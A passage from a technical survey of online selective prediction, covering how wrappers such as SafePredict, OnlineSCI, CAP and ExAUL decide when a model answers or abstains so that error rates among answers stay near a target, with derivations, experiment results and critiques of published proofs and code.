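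### Why α must shrink as the stream grows

The guarantee fails if α is fixed. Suppose the base model is always wrong, with ε = 5%, η = 0.5 and α = 0.001. Each error pushes w down and each shift pushes it up, so w settles at about 0.0026. The wrapper then answers about 2,600 of every million inputs, all wrongly. The number of answers grows without limit while the error rate among them stays at 100%, which violates the long-run guarantee.

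With α = 1/T, the shifts add only about 2.6 wrong answers over the whole stream, however long it is. Kocak and colleagues therefore require α to be at most a constant divided by T. The user must know T, the length of the stream, in advance, because both α and their formula for the learning rate depend on it. If a service sets α for 10,000 inputs and then runs for a million, αT is a hundred times larger than planned.

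The user can avoid this by letting α fall over time. The bound for a varying α replaces αT + α²T with the sum of −ln(1 − αₜ), which is finite whenever the αₜ have a finite sum. A finite sum is also necessary, because when the base model is always wrong, the number of answers the wrapper gives is at least the sum of the αₜ.

This condition rules out 1/t, an obvious choice for the rate in round t. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) uses that rate in an algorithm like Fixed Share and proves a good regret bound that holds for every T. In SafePredict, these rates would add up to roughly ln T over T rounds, so the number of wrong answers from a useless model would grow slowly but without limit.

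*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) uses a slightly faster decline, with a rate of about 1/(t ln² t), for another relative of Fixed Share. These rates sum to less than 1, so the limit on SafePredict's excess would be no larger than with α = 1/T, for a stream of any length. Recovery from a bad period that ends after a million inputs would take a little over a third longer than with α = 1/T. Kocak and colleagues kept α constant in their experiments, so the schedule has a guarantee, but no published experiment has tested it with SafePredict.

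### Simulated streams

Kocak and colleagues first tested weight shifting in 2017, on 12 streams of 50,000 simulated losses with ε = 5% and w₁ = 0.5. In eight streams, the base model's error rate alternated between a low and a high value in equal blocks, changing 5 or 10 times. In the other four, it was constant. For comparison, an "oracle" that knew the true error rate answered when that rate was at most 5% and refused otherwise.

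The table gives the answer rate for six of the streams, with the error rate among answers in brackets.

| Base model's error rate | Changes | Oracle | α = 0 | α = 1/T | α = 10/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0 | 100% | 59.2% (4.5%) | 75.1% (4.5%) | 97.5% (4.6%) |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0.7% (8.2%) | 1.1% (8.5%) | 2.7% (7.4%) |
| 2.5% or 10% | 5 | 50% | 19.9% (4.6%) | 57.9% (4.9%) | 60.2% (4.0%) |
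| 2.5% or 10% | 10 | 54.5% | 8.3% (3.3%) | 41.9% (4.8%) | 65.7% (4.4%) |
| 4.5% or 25% | 5 | 50% | 10.0% (5.2%) | 20.5% (5.0%) | 46.2% (5.2%) |
| 4.5% or 25% | 10 | 54.5% | 5.3% (5.0%) | 9.4% (5.3%) | 35.1% (5.1%) |

In the released code, *Experiments on Synthetic Data*, the streams begin with a low-error block. In the four streams with five changes, this block is a sixth of the stream. Without weight shifting, SafePredict answered between 10% and 20% of inputs in these streams, about what it would answer if it answered in the first block and seldom afterwards. Weight shifting recovered most of the lost answers when the low error rate was well below the target. When the low error rate was only just below the target, recovery was slower, and frequent changes left less time to recover.

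Weight shifting helped even when the base model's error rate did not change. A steady error rate of 4.5% is only slightly below the target, so without weight shifting, a few early errors can keep w low for a long time.

In three of the eight streams with changes, SafePredict with weight shifting answered more often than the oracle for at least one value of α. A wrapper can answer more often than the oracle and still meet the target, because the oracle does not maximize the answer rate under a target on the average error rate. For example, if the base model's error rate is 2.5% on half of the inputs and 10% on the rest, a wrapper that answers all of the first half and half of the second has an error rate of 5% and an answer rate of 75%.

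In the streams where the base model met the 5% error target for long periods, at most 5.35% of SafePredict's answers were wrong. When the base model never met the target, SafePredict's few answers were much less reliable. With a constant base-model error rate of 25% and α = 10/T, SafePredict answered about 0.2% of inputs, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

That last figure is suspiciously low. The simulated errors are independent, so no wrapper can tell which predictions are right, and about 25% of the answers should be wrong. A likely explanation is that the code for the tests on real data, *Experiments on Real Data*, updates w on each round's loss before using it as the probability of having answered in that round. A wrong prediction therefore reduces its own weight in the error count. The same order of steps in the simulations would explain their low error rates. The effect is small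 when w is close to 1, so it matters less for streams with many answers, but the reported error rates are probably somewhat too low.

### Handwritten digits

The first test on real data used 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Kocak and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, as the base model and retrained it after every 100 images. From image 5,001 on, they applied a random permutation to the labels, so that an image of a 3 might now have the label 8. The target error rate was 8% and α was 10/T = 0.001.

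The experiment compared SafePredict with a confidence threshold that was recalculated every 100 images by cross-validation, which trains the model on part of the past data and checks its errors on the rest. The threshold's error rate exceeded the target after the change. A hundred images after the change, 98% of the data used to set the threshold still had the old labels, so the forest's confident predictions still appeared reliable.

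SafePredict's error rate also rose at the change but stayed close to the target, because the wrapper stopped answering as errors accumulated. Before the change, it answered less often than thresholding did, because it cannot distinguish easy digits from hard ones.

Here too, the code records w after the update instead of before it. With α = 10/T, the learning rate starts at about 2.5. If w is 0.5 when the base model makes an error, the update lowers it to 0.09, and the code counts 0.09 of a wrong answer instead of 0.5. The comparison with the threshold method probably still holds, because that method failed by continuing to answer with outdated labels. But the plotted error rates don't reliably show how closely SafePredict met the target.

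### Stacking and forgetting

Kocak and colleagues also ran SafePredict on top of the confidence threshold, so that it considered only the predictions that passed. Before the change, the combination answered almost as often as the threshold alone. Afterwards, it kept the reported error rate near the target but refused many more digits. SafePredict had detected that the threshold no longer worked, but the forest was still learning from 5,000 images with the old labels.

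The "amnesic" variant uses these refusals as a signal to discard old data:

1. Every 100 inputs, look at the predictions that passed the confidence threshold.
2. If SafePredict refused more than half of them, discard all data from before the last 100 inputs.
3. Retrain the base model and reset the threshold on what remains.

This variant had the highest answer rate of the SafePredict wrappers after the change. The guarantee holds because SafePredict's proof covers base models that change at any time, including in response to the wrapper's refusals.

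The trigger can also fire when the data have not changed. A model retrained on only 100 examples may miss the target error rate, which causes more refusals and then another reset. The released code includes two stricter triggers that the paper did not use, and one of them requires a minimum gap between resets. In the revised version by Kocak and colleagues, a reset requires that SafePredict's average probability of answering fall below 1% over the last 200 inputs.

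The supplementary material repeats the random-forest experiment on six other datasets and reports the same conclusions. The tasks include recognising letters, with a target error rate of 12%, and predicting forest types, with a target of 25%. Each target was roughly the error rate of a random forest trained on 2,500 other examples from the same dataset, so the base model could be expected to reach it after a few thousand inputs. A user who wanted a 5% error rate on the forest data would probably have received very few answers.

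### Neural networks and more frequent changes

In a harder test in the revised version, Kocak and colleagues used small neural networks and changed the labels every 2,000 inputs in streams of 10,000 digits, film reviews or Reuters news articles, with ε = 5% and α = 5/T. With the confidence threshold alone, the error rate exceeded the target on all three datasets.

On the Reuters articles, the base model never reached the target. SafePredict refused almost everything, as intended, with an expected 16.44 answers out of 10,000. Weight shifting accounts for at least five of these answers, because w was never below 0.0005. Refusing so often did not make the remaining answers safer, and SafePredict's error rate was far above 5%.

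Kocak and colleagues published the final journal version in 2021, and none of these experiments uses a model like those behind current question-answering services. Retraining a random forest on 100 examples takes seconds, while a service that uses a large language model can usually reset only its threshold or a small model on top. The experiments also permuted the labels suddenly, which makes most predictions wrong at once and is easy to detect from the losses. They did not test a gradual rise in the error rate, such as from 4% to 6%.

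In every experiment, the wrapper also received the true label after each input, including inputs it refused. Weight shifting needs the labels for refused inputs, because without them the wrapper cannot raise w quickly when the refused predictions become correct.

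## Moving the confidence threshold as labels arrive

A fixed confidence threshold separates easy questions from hard ones, but it goes out of date when the data change. SafePredict adapts to such changes, but it answers easy and hard questions with the same probability. A wrapper can instead use a confidence threshold and adjust it slightly after each label. This method comes from work on prediction sets and must be modified to control the error rate among answers.

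### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for streams whose distribution drifts. An ordinary conformal predictor uses the same miss rate α in every round to find its cut-off. The adaptive version uses a moving level a, which changes after each round:

a ← a + γ(α − m),

where m is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed step size. A miss lowers a, so the next set is larger. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

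The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If M of the first T sets miss, the level has moved by γ(αT − M) in total, which means that

M − αT = (starting level − final level)/γ.

The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. The set contains every label when the level is below 0, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. The set is empty when the level is above 1, so it must miss and the level falls. A level that starts at 0.05 therefore stays between −0.0095 and 1.0005. After 10,000 rounds, the number of misses is at most 6 above the expected 500 and at most 95 below it. The miss rate is therefore between 4.05% and 5.06% on every sequence, even if an adversary chooses the data.

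This guarantee applies to all rounds taken together. As with ordinary prediction sets, the misses can all fall in the rounds whose set contains exactly one label, so a wrapper that answers only in those rounds can have an error rate far above α. When α = 0.05, a method that returns every label in 95% of rounds and the empty set in the rest also meets the guarantee.

One repair is to update the level only in the rounds the user cares about. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, show that the same sum then limits the miss rate among the selected rounds. With N selected rounds, the miss rate differs from α by at most

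(max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + γ) / (γN),

where a₁ is the starting level. But this still relies on sets that may contain every label, and a service that must give one answer has no such option.

### A threshold that moves only after answers

For single answers, the quantity to move is the confidence threshold τ itself. The wrapper answers when the base model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, is at least τ. It then updates τ as follows:

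1. After a wrong answer, raise τ by γ(1 − ε).
2. After a right answer, lower τ by γε.
3. After a refusal, leave τ unchanged.

This is a fixed-step version of a rule by Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*. The changes are γ times those of the running account from the first section, so at any time

(wrong answers) − ε × (all answers) = (τ − τ₁)/γ,

where τ₁ is the starting threshold. The wrapper never answers when τ is above 1, so the last wrong answer can take τ to at most 1 + γ(1 − ε). The total excess of wrong answers is therefore at most

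(1 − τ₁)/γ + 1 − ε.

With γ = 0.01, τ₁ = 0.5 and a target error rate of ε = 5%, the wrapper can make at most 50.95 more errors than the target allows, however long the stream. After 10,000 answers, its error rate can exceed the target by at most about 0.5 percentage points.

The wrapper makes no random choices, so its bound holds on every run, not only on average. An adversary who knows the code can make every answer wrong, but the wrapper then gives at most 53 answers before it stops. The wrapper needs to be told only whether the answers it gave were right, while SafePredict also needs a label after every refusal.

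In the example of easy and hard questions, the old threshold gave an error rate of 7.5% on the new mix. A moving threshold τ rises until the error rate among answers is about 5%, if some higher threshold achieves that. By the identity above, each rise of 0.1 in τ requires exactly ten excess errors at γ = 0.01. A larger γ reduces the number of excess errors required, but a single error then raises τ more, and the wrapper refuses many safe questions afterwards.

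A long run of right answers causes a different problem. After 10,000 of them, the threshold τ has fallen from 0.5 to −4.5. If the base model then starts giving wrong answers with 90% confidence, the wrapper lets 569 of them through before it refuses. Humbert and colleagues avoid this by raising the threshold after any answer given while it is below zero, even a right one. This keeps the threshold close to zero or above, so the wrapper refuses after about 95 wrong answers. The limit on excess errors still holds because the extra rises only make the wrapper more cautious.

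### When the wrapper stops for good

Suppose 10% of the base model's predictions are wrong and confidence does not help identify them. After about 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, τ passes 1 and the wrapper stops answering. This is the right outcome, since no wrapper that is valid on all data can keep answering in this case. But if the operators then replace the base model with a flawless one, the wrapper will never answer again, because τ changes only when the wrapper answers.

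Adaptive conformal inference avoids this freeze because it returns every label when its level is below zero, which counts as a hit and raises the level again. Refusing to predict is the natural counterpart to returning every label, but a refusal leaves the running tally unchanged.

One could let the threshold drift down by a small amount γρ after each refusal. Adding up the changes as before gives a new limit on excess errors:

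(1 − τ₁)/γ + 1 − ε + ρ × (number of refusals).

If ρ = ε, a refusal counts as much as a right answer, and the rule controls only the number of wrong answers per input. With a smaller ρ, the drift adds little to the error rate among answers if the wrapper answers often. For ρ = 0.001 and an answer rate of 50%, it adds at most 0.1 percentage points. If the answer rate is 1%, it can add 9.9 points.

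If the base model is always wrong, the wrapper violates the long-run guarantee for any fixed ρ. With ρ = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, it answers again after about every 950 refusals. It gives about 1,100 wrong answers in the first million inputs and keeps answering indefinitely. SafePredict has the same problem when the share of weight it shifts in each round stays fixed.

The user can instead cap the total drift. If the drift stops once the values of ρ add up to 10, it can cause at most ten more excess errors over the whole stream, but it can also lower the threshold by at most 0.1 in total. If the threshold is stuck just above 1, that is enough for the wrapper to start making predictions again when the new base model's confidence often reaches 0.98, but not when it never exceeds 0.85.

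### Online selective conformal inference

OnlineSCI, the method of Humbert and colleagues, uses steps that shrink as the number of answers grows, so the threshold can settle. With a fixed step, the threshold keeps fluctuating even on i.i.d. data, so the probability that the next answer is wrong keeps changing too.

Let γⱼ be the step after the j-th answer. If the steps never increase, Humbert and colleagues prove that after J answers the error rate among answers is at most about

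ε + (1 + γ₁)/(J × γ_J)

on any sequence. The faster the steps shrink, the weaker this limit becomes. The table compares a fixed step with steps that shrink as a power of j.

| Step size | Excess permitted after 10,000 answers | Answers needed for an excess of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 point | about 10,000 |
| j^(−0.6) | 5 points | about 570,000 |
| j^(−0.75) | 20 points | 1.6 billion |

Humbert and colleagues recommend the exponent 0.75 as a default because it gives the best rate in their theorem for i.i.d. data. A fixed step would be better for a service that may face adversaries or frequent shifts.

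On i.i.d. data, the theorem covers base models that are retrained after every round. If the estimated class probabilities approach the true ones, the threshold converges to that of the best possible rule, which answers when the true probability of being right is high enough. The probability that the next answer is wrong converges to the target ε. To be achievable, ε must be higher than the error rate on the safest inputs.

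If the scores stay fixed, the error in the threshold shrinks roughly like t^(−1/4) after t rounds, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. The threshold then converges to the best value for those scores, but the scores themselves may be poor. Retraining fixes this but can slow convergence. In a related task, where the wrapper selects inputs whose outcome probably exceeds a given value, Humbert and colleagues derive an additional error term of t^(−1/(4+2d)) for smooth problems with d features. With ten features, halving that term takes about 17 million times as many rounds.

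These results hold except with some probability δ, which includes the chance that the threshold freezes after an unlucky start. Humbert and colleagues show that methods of this kind cannot avoid some such risk. For example, to be valid on all data, a wrapper that learns only from its own answers must stop answering for good if every answer is wrong. A good base model can also begin with enough wrong answers to trigger this stop, because the wrapper's feedback up to that point is the same in both cases.

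The probability of freezing depends heavily on the first steps, though Humbert and colleagues describe it as small in practice. In their two-class simulation, the target is 10%, the threshold starts at 0.8 and the first step is 0.5. If the first answer is wrong, the threshold rises to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.25 and the wrapper freezes. If the first answer is right and the second wrong, the threshold reaches 1.02 and the wrapper also freezes. For this simulated distribution, with the true class probabilities as scores, the wrapper freezes in one of these two ways in about 22% of runs. Since the theorem adds δ to the target, its upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer is then at least 32%.

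A first step of 0.1 would prevent freezing within the first two answers. But if later steps are scaled down in the same way, the limit on the excess for arbitrary sequences is more than 100 percentage points after 10,000 answers, so it rules nothing out.

The suggested remedy is to restart a frozen wrapper with a better starting threshold and first step, and possibly a different model. The guarantee then covers the answers given since the restart. Each restart allows a new set of excess errors, so if the base model is useless and the operators keep restarting, the overall error rate stays at 100%. Restarts preserve the long-run guarantee only if they become rare compared with answers.

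In experiments, OnlineSCI kept the error rate among answers near the target on simulated data and on a stream of 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and deer. Adaptive conformal inference, set to answer only when its prediction set contained one label, had an error rate above the target on both. The simulated data were i.i.d. and the photographs came from a single dataset, so these experiments support the claims about i.i.d. data but do not test the guarantee under distribution shift.

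### The false coverage rate

In other work, the selection rule is separate from the error target. A user first selects inputs, for example drug candidates with a high predicted effect, and then wants reliable prediction intervals for them. The false coverage proportion is the share of reported intervals that miss the true value, or zero if none are reported. The false coverage rate is its expected value. If a single answer is treated as a one-label set, the false coverage proportion is the share of answers that are wrong.

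The false coverage rate is therefore an average of the error rates of individual runs. This average can differ from the probability that a given answer is wrong, as in the first section's example of a wrapper that stops after a right answer.

CAP, short for "calibration after adaptive pick", is a method for controlling this rate. In their first version, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *CAP*, mainly consider rules that depend on earlier decisions about which inputs to select, but not on whether the resulting intervals were right. This excludes a wrapper that stops after a right answer. When CAP selects an input, it works as follows:

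1. Pick labelled examples from the past that are comparable to the selected input.
2. Find the conformal cut-off q from the base model's errors on those examples.
3. Report the interval of width 2q around the prediction.

In one simulated run with a target miss rate α of 10%, 7.62% of CAP's intervals missed the true value. Ordinary conformal intervals, calibrated on all past examples, missed 20.95% of the selected values. LORD-CI missed 1.59% because its intervals were very wide. It requires the nominal miss rates over all rounds, including those without a report, to add up to at most α times the number of reports. If it reports on one input in ten, its average nominal rate can be at most α/10.

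When a prediction is too uncertain, CAP can only widen the interval, not refuse the input. It is still relevant to refusal wrappers because any wrapper that recalibrates on its own history has to decide which past examples to use.

### Which past examples are comparable

One option is to use every past example that the current rule would have selected. This works if the examples come from a separate labelled set that had no influence on the rule. It can fail if they come from the stream itself, because those examples helped determine the rule.

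For instance, suppose a service reports an interval at night only if at least 17 of the day's 20 questions were easy. Whenever it reports, the day's questions are mostly easy, but the night question is as likely to be hard as on any other night. The day's questions and the night question are then not exchangeable, even though all the questions are i.i.d., and the interval is too narrow.

The first version of CAP added the condition that a past example counted only if the rule in force when it arrived would have made the same decision about the new input. Swapping the two inputs then leaves every past decision unchanged, and Bao and colleagues concluded that the intervals were valid.

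Sale and Ramdas found a gap in this argument. The swap leaves the decisions unchanged, but it can change which other examples satisfy the condition, because each of them is compared with the new input. The calibration set may therefore differ after the swap, and the new input may no longer be equally likely to have each rank within it.

They confirmed the failure in a simulation much like the night-time example, with 10 separate examples, 20 rounds and a target miss rate of 40%. Over a million runs, the first version of CAP failed to meet the target. So did calibrating on all past data, and calibrating on all past examples that the current rule would select. The early selection rule, as printed, starts with a threshold of zero and would never select an input, so the formula probably lacks a constant. But the gap in the proof does not depend on the simulation.

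Sale and Ramdas's method, EXPRESS, uses a past example only if every earlier rule would have made the same decision on it as on the new input. The calibration examples then share the same history of decisions, and reordering them does not change the set. Sale and Ramdas prove that, if the data are exchangeable and the rules do not depend on the individual examples, the interval misses the true label with probability at most α given any pattern of past decisions. This also keeps the false coverage rate at or below α.

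The drawback is a small calibration set. In the simulation, 17.7% of the intervals were infinitely wide, and this share increased over time in a longer simulation. A target of 40% is also unusually lenient. A finite interval requires only two calibration examples at that target but 19 at a 5% target, so infinite intervals would be far more common at 5%.

Sale and Ramdas offer two variants to reduce this problem. One compares decisions only over the last k rounds and uses only examples from those rounds and the separate set. The other computes one interval with EXPRESS and one from the separate examples, divides α between them, and reports their overlap. Both remained valid in the simulations and gave far fewer infinite intervals.

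### The revised version of CAP

*CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, adds the missing condition that the rest of the calibration set must also stay the same after a swap. Its new rule compares past decisions only for rounds whose inputs the current rule would select, which closes the gap. The calibration set always includes every example EXPRESS would use. For i.i.d. data, the miss rate given selection and the false coverage rate are both at most α.

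The new rule can still leave too few examples and produce infinite intervals. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend, in two situations, using every past example that the current selection rule would accept. The first is when the selection rule only becomes stricter. Any input that passes now would also have passed every earlier rule, so swapping two such inputs changes no past decision. The second is when the selection rule eventually stops depending on any single past example, after which the guarantee applies.

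Their drug discovery test included a rule of the stricter kind. A neural network predicted how strongly a drug binds to a target protein, and the rule selected drug-protein pairs with predictions above a cut-off that rose from 8 to 9 as selections accumulated. Over 50 runs with 2,000 pairs each, the false coverage rate was close to the 10% target for this rule and three others.

CAP also covers rules that compare a new input's score with past scores, such as selecting the top 30%. CAP then uses a past example if it would be selected after trading places with the new input. The guarantee for each selected input is exact, but the proven limit on the false coverage rate is loose for short streams. If 30% of inputs are selected and the target is 10%, the limit is above 100% after 10,000 rounds, about 12% after 100,000 and 10.2% after a million.

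### CAP when the data shift

All of these guarantees require i.i.d. or exchangeable data. For other data, Bao and colleagues combine CAP with DtACI, an extension of adaptive conformal inference that runs several step sizes at once and chooses among them with exponential weights, much as SafePredict chooses between answering and refusing. The moving level changes only after selected rounds. If the number of selected rounds grows without limit and the learning rates shrink to zero, the false coverage rate converges to α under any distribution shift.

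The proof guarantees little for streams of realistic length. The experiments use step sizes from 0.008 to 0.256 and select about 600 of 2,000 inputs. With these settings, one term of the bound alone allows a deviation of 31 percentage points, and the other term is larger. The evidence for shorter streams is therefore mostly experimental.

Bao and colleagues tested CAP combined with DtACI on i.i.d. data, a slow drift, a sudden change after 200 rounds and a time series with dependent noise, each with a 10% target. DtACI alone exceeded the target in all four cases because it corrected for misses over all rounds. CAP alone met the target only on the i.i.d. data. The combination stayed close to the target in all four.

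They also predicted the daily volatility of Nvidia's share price, using a target of 5% and reporting intervals only for days with high predicted volatility. The combination of CAP and DtACI again approached the target over time, while CAP alone exceeded it. DtACI alone gave much wider intervals.

In these experiments, the method received the true value after every round, so it could calibrate on all past examples, including those for which it had reported no prediction. A service that receives feedback only on its answers would have fewer and less representative past examples to calibrate on.

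## When labels are seen only for answered inputs

A service that relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons gets feedback only on the drafts it sends. SafePredict cannot run on this feedback because it needs the base model's loss after every refusal. The simple threshold rule from the previous section can run on it, but once its threshold exceeds every confidence score, it never answers again. To resume answering, a wrapper has to send some drafts without evidence from past feedback that they are likely to be right.

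### What a refusal hides

A wrapper that has stopped answering receives no labels, so it cannot measure whether its base model has improved. Higher confidence scores would not show that it had, because an inaccurate model can also produce high scores.

The wrapper can detect an improvement in the base model only by answering some inputs. If it answers each input with probability ρ, it waits 1/ρ inputs on average for its next answer. If the base model is still always wrong, the wrapper gives about ρT wrong answers over T inputs. With ρ = 0.001, the delay is about 1,000 inputs and the wrapper gives about 1,000 wrong answers per million inputs. Lowering ρ to 0.0001 cuts the wrong answers to about 100 per million but raises the delay to about 10,000 inputs.

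Prediction sets have a milder version of this problem. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) study the case where the true label is revealed only if the prediction set contains it. For example, a user can point out the right document only if the search results include it. When the right label is uncertain, the method can return a larger set, which is both safer and more likely to reveal the label, whereas a refusal wrapper's safe option is to refuse, which reveals no label.

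Missing labels also matter less if the correct labels follow one fixed rule from a known class of classifiers. Blanchard and colleagues give a learner that uses labels only to rule out classifiers after mistakes. It needs no label after a refusal, and it observes every mistake because a label follows every prediction. If an oblivious adversary chooses the inserted inputs, the learner's guarantee matches the full-feedback guarantee up to constant factors and a small number of extra refusals. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) also relies on infrequent updates, but has to change a step that normally uses the labels of refused inputs. Neither approach helps a wrapper whose base model may change, because past mistakes then can't be used to rule anything out.

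### Earlier work on limited feedback

Gangrade and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the label arrives only after a refusal. Their algorithm, VUE, chooses among N classifiers, each of which may itself refuse some inputs:

1. Keep every classifier that has no observed mistakes.
2. If all remaining classifiers agree on an input, do what they do.
3. If they disagree, refuse with probability p, and use the label to discard every classifier that was wrong.
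4. If they disagree and the wrapper does not refuse, give one of the labels they suggest.

The wrapper keeps a bad classifier until that classifier is wrong on an input the wrapper deliberately refuses, which takes about 1/p mistakes. A higher p means fewer mistakes but more refusals. With 10 classifiers, a million inputs and p = 2%, the bounds at 95% confidence are about 27,000 mistakes and 20,400 more refusals than the best classifier that makes no mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the number of mistakes times the number of extra refusals must grow at least roughly in proportion to T. In the example with ρ, the wrong answers times the delay gives the same product. But in their setting the wrapper learns by refusing, which is safe, whereas with answered-only feedback it has to risk errors to learn.

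*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies learning when labels are seen only for answered inputs. As in Chow's rule, each refusal incurs a fixed loss c. In each round, the algorithm follows one of K experts, each a classifier paired with a rule for refusing, such as a confidence threshold. If the algorithm answers, it sees the true label and can compute every expert's loss. If it refuses, it knows only the losses of the experts that would also have refused, which are all c.

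Averaging the observed losses would be misleading. Suppose one expert answers only easy questions and another answers everything. While the algorithm follows the first, it observes the second's loss only on easy questions, so the second looks better than it is. For adversarial data, Cortes and colleagues' EXP3-ABS algorithm corrects this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. A loss that had a 10% chance of being observed counts ten times, which makes the estimate right on average. The algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is at most √(2(1 + c²) T ln K).

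### Thresholds as bandit arms

Lee, Jung and Park designed ExAUL for users who have a target error rate instead of a penalty for refusals. They first posted the paper in June 2025 and have revised it since. An earlier version, *From Bandit Regret to FDR Control*, called the method ExSUL.

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, where the player learns only the loss of the arm it picked. In ExAUL, the arms are H evenly spaced confidence thresholds from 0 to 1. Confidence scores are always below 1, so the highest threshold refuses every input. Each threshold has a weight, and each round has four steps:

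1. Draw a threshold τ with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Answer if the draft's confidence is at least τ, and refuse otherwise.
3. Calculate the loss of that decision, using the feedback if there was an answer.
4. Lower the weight of every threshold that would have made the same decision.

The loss in step 3 combines a penalty for refusing with a penalty for errors. The first is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The second uses SafePredict's losses: 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and ε for a refusal. The error penalty gets λ times the weight of the refusal penalty, which gives these losses:

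| Decision | Loss | With 30,000 inputs and ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | λ/(1 + λ) | 0.994 |
| Refusal | (1 + λε)/(1 + λ) | 0.055 |

Lee and colleagues set λ to √T, which is 173 for 30,000 inputs.

Step 4 is called feedback unlocking. If the draft's confidence is 0.7 and the wrapper answers, it would have sent the same draft and had the same loss with any threshold up to 0.7. With 1,000 thresholds, one thumbs-down therefore counts against about 700 of them. If the wrapper refuses, all thresholds above 0.7 get the loss of a refusal.

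The weights change as in Exp3-IX, a standard bandit algorithm. Let P be the total probability of the thresholds that agree with τ in this round. Then

estimated loss = loss / (γ + P),

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × estimated loss).

Dividing by P corrects for the rounds in which the loss stays hidden, as in EXP3-ABS. The small constant γ keeps the estimate from growing very large when P is close to zero. Lee and colleagues set η = 2γ = √(ln(H)/T), which is about 0.015 for 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 inputs.

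For example, suppose the thresholds up to 0.7 have a total probability of 60%. If the wrapper answers and the draft is wrong, those thresholds have an estimated loss of 0.994/0.608 = 1.64, and their weights fall by 2.5%. If the wrapper refuses, the weights of the thresholds above 0.7 fall by 0.2%.

These small reductions after refusals slowly raise the probability of answering, so ExAUL can start answering again after a period in which the base model was often wrong. Suppose every draft has the same confidence and the base model is always wrong. With the settings above, the wrapper eventually answers about one input in 2,200. If the base model then becomes always right, the probability of answering takes about 9,000 more inputs to return to one half. Recovery is slow because a right answer has zero loss and changes no weights, so only refusals raise the probability.

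### From regret to an error rate

Comparing ExAUL with the threshold that always refuses turns a bound on its regret into a bound on its errors. SafePredict's always-refusing expert serves the same purpose.

Suppose the wrapper gives A answers in T rounds, of which W are wrong. Multiplying all losses by 1 + λ removes the fractions, so the totals are

wrapper: λW + (1 + λε)(T − A),

always refusing: (1 + λε)T.

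The wrapper's total minus the other is λ(W − εA) − A. Regret measures the wrapper against the best threshold in hindsight, which does at least as well as always refusing. The regret is therefore at least this difference divided by 1 + λ, and rearranging gives

W − εA ≤ [A + (1 + λ) × regret] / λ.

The left-hand side is the number of wrong answers minus ε times the total number of answers. The inequality holds for every sequence of inputs and for any algorithm that chooses among thresholds, whatever feedback it receives. If λ = √T and the regret grows like √T, the excess errors on the left-hand side grow no faster than √T.

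The proof of the regret bound makes no assumptions about the questions, the confidence scores or the accuracy of the base model. It requires a finite set of thresholds, and the adversary must choose each question and its correct answer without knowing which threshold the wrapper will draw.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ExAUL's regret is at most

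4√(T ln H) + (1 + √(T/ln H)) ln(2/δ).

For 30,000 inputs, 1,000 thresholds and δ = 5%, this bound is about 2,070. The corresponding bound for Exp3-IX without unlocking is above 40,000, which is useless here because the regret cannot exceed the number of rounds, 30,000.

With 2,070 in the inequality, there can be at most about 2,080 + A/173 excess errors. That limit is 2,253, or 0.075 per input, if the wrapper answers every input, and 2,166 if it answers half of them. In the second case, a 5% target allows 750 wrong answers out of 15,000. Adding the 2,166 excess errors brings the theorem's limit to about 2,916 wrong answers, an error rate of 19%.

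The table shows how the guaranteed error rate depends on the answer rate when the target is 5%.

| Answer rate | 30,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 19.4% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 40.2% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 74.9% | 17.0% |
| 5% | no limit | 29.0% |

At a 50% answer rate, it would take about six million inputs to bring the guaranteed rate down to 6%.

The bound weakens at low answer rates because it limits excess errors per input rather than per answer. ExAUL is therefore not valid in the sense Kocak and colleagues use for SafePredict. If the base model is always wrong, the number of answers still grows roughly like √T, and all of them are wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is uninformative when the answer rate tends to zero.

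Some of the looseness is avoidable. If the refusal cost c in EXP3-ABS is set to ε, its regret against an always-refusing expert equals the excess, W − εA. For 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 inputs, the bound of Cortes and colleagues then limits the expected excess to 645 errors, while ExAUL's bound is about 2,030 at a 50% answer rate. One difference is that EXP3-ABS can update the refusing experts in every round, because the loss of a refusal never depends on the label, while ExAUL updates the refusing thresholds only after a refusal. Lee and colleagues did not test EXP3-ABS, so it is unclear how much this difference matters in practice.

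### Results on a fixed mix of questions

In the current version of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, 2026) and Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) on questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. They computed a confidence score for each draft answer by sampling five more answers to the same question and measuring how well these supported the draft. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, provided the feedback by comparing each draft with the reference answer.

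Another test used single claims from longer texts. GPT-5.4-nano wrote 987 responses to questions from the ASQA dataset. These responses yielded 3,528 factual claims, and the wrapper decided which to keep. The table gives the error rate among answers or kept claims. The target was 20% for Natural Questions and 30% for the claims.

| Method | Natural Questions, GPT-5.4 | Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 | ASQA claims |
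|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 28.2% | 44.8% | 47.8% |
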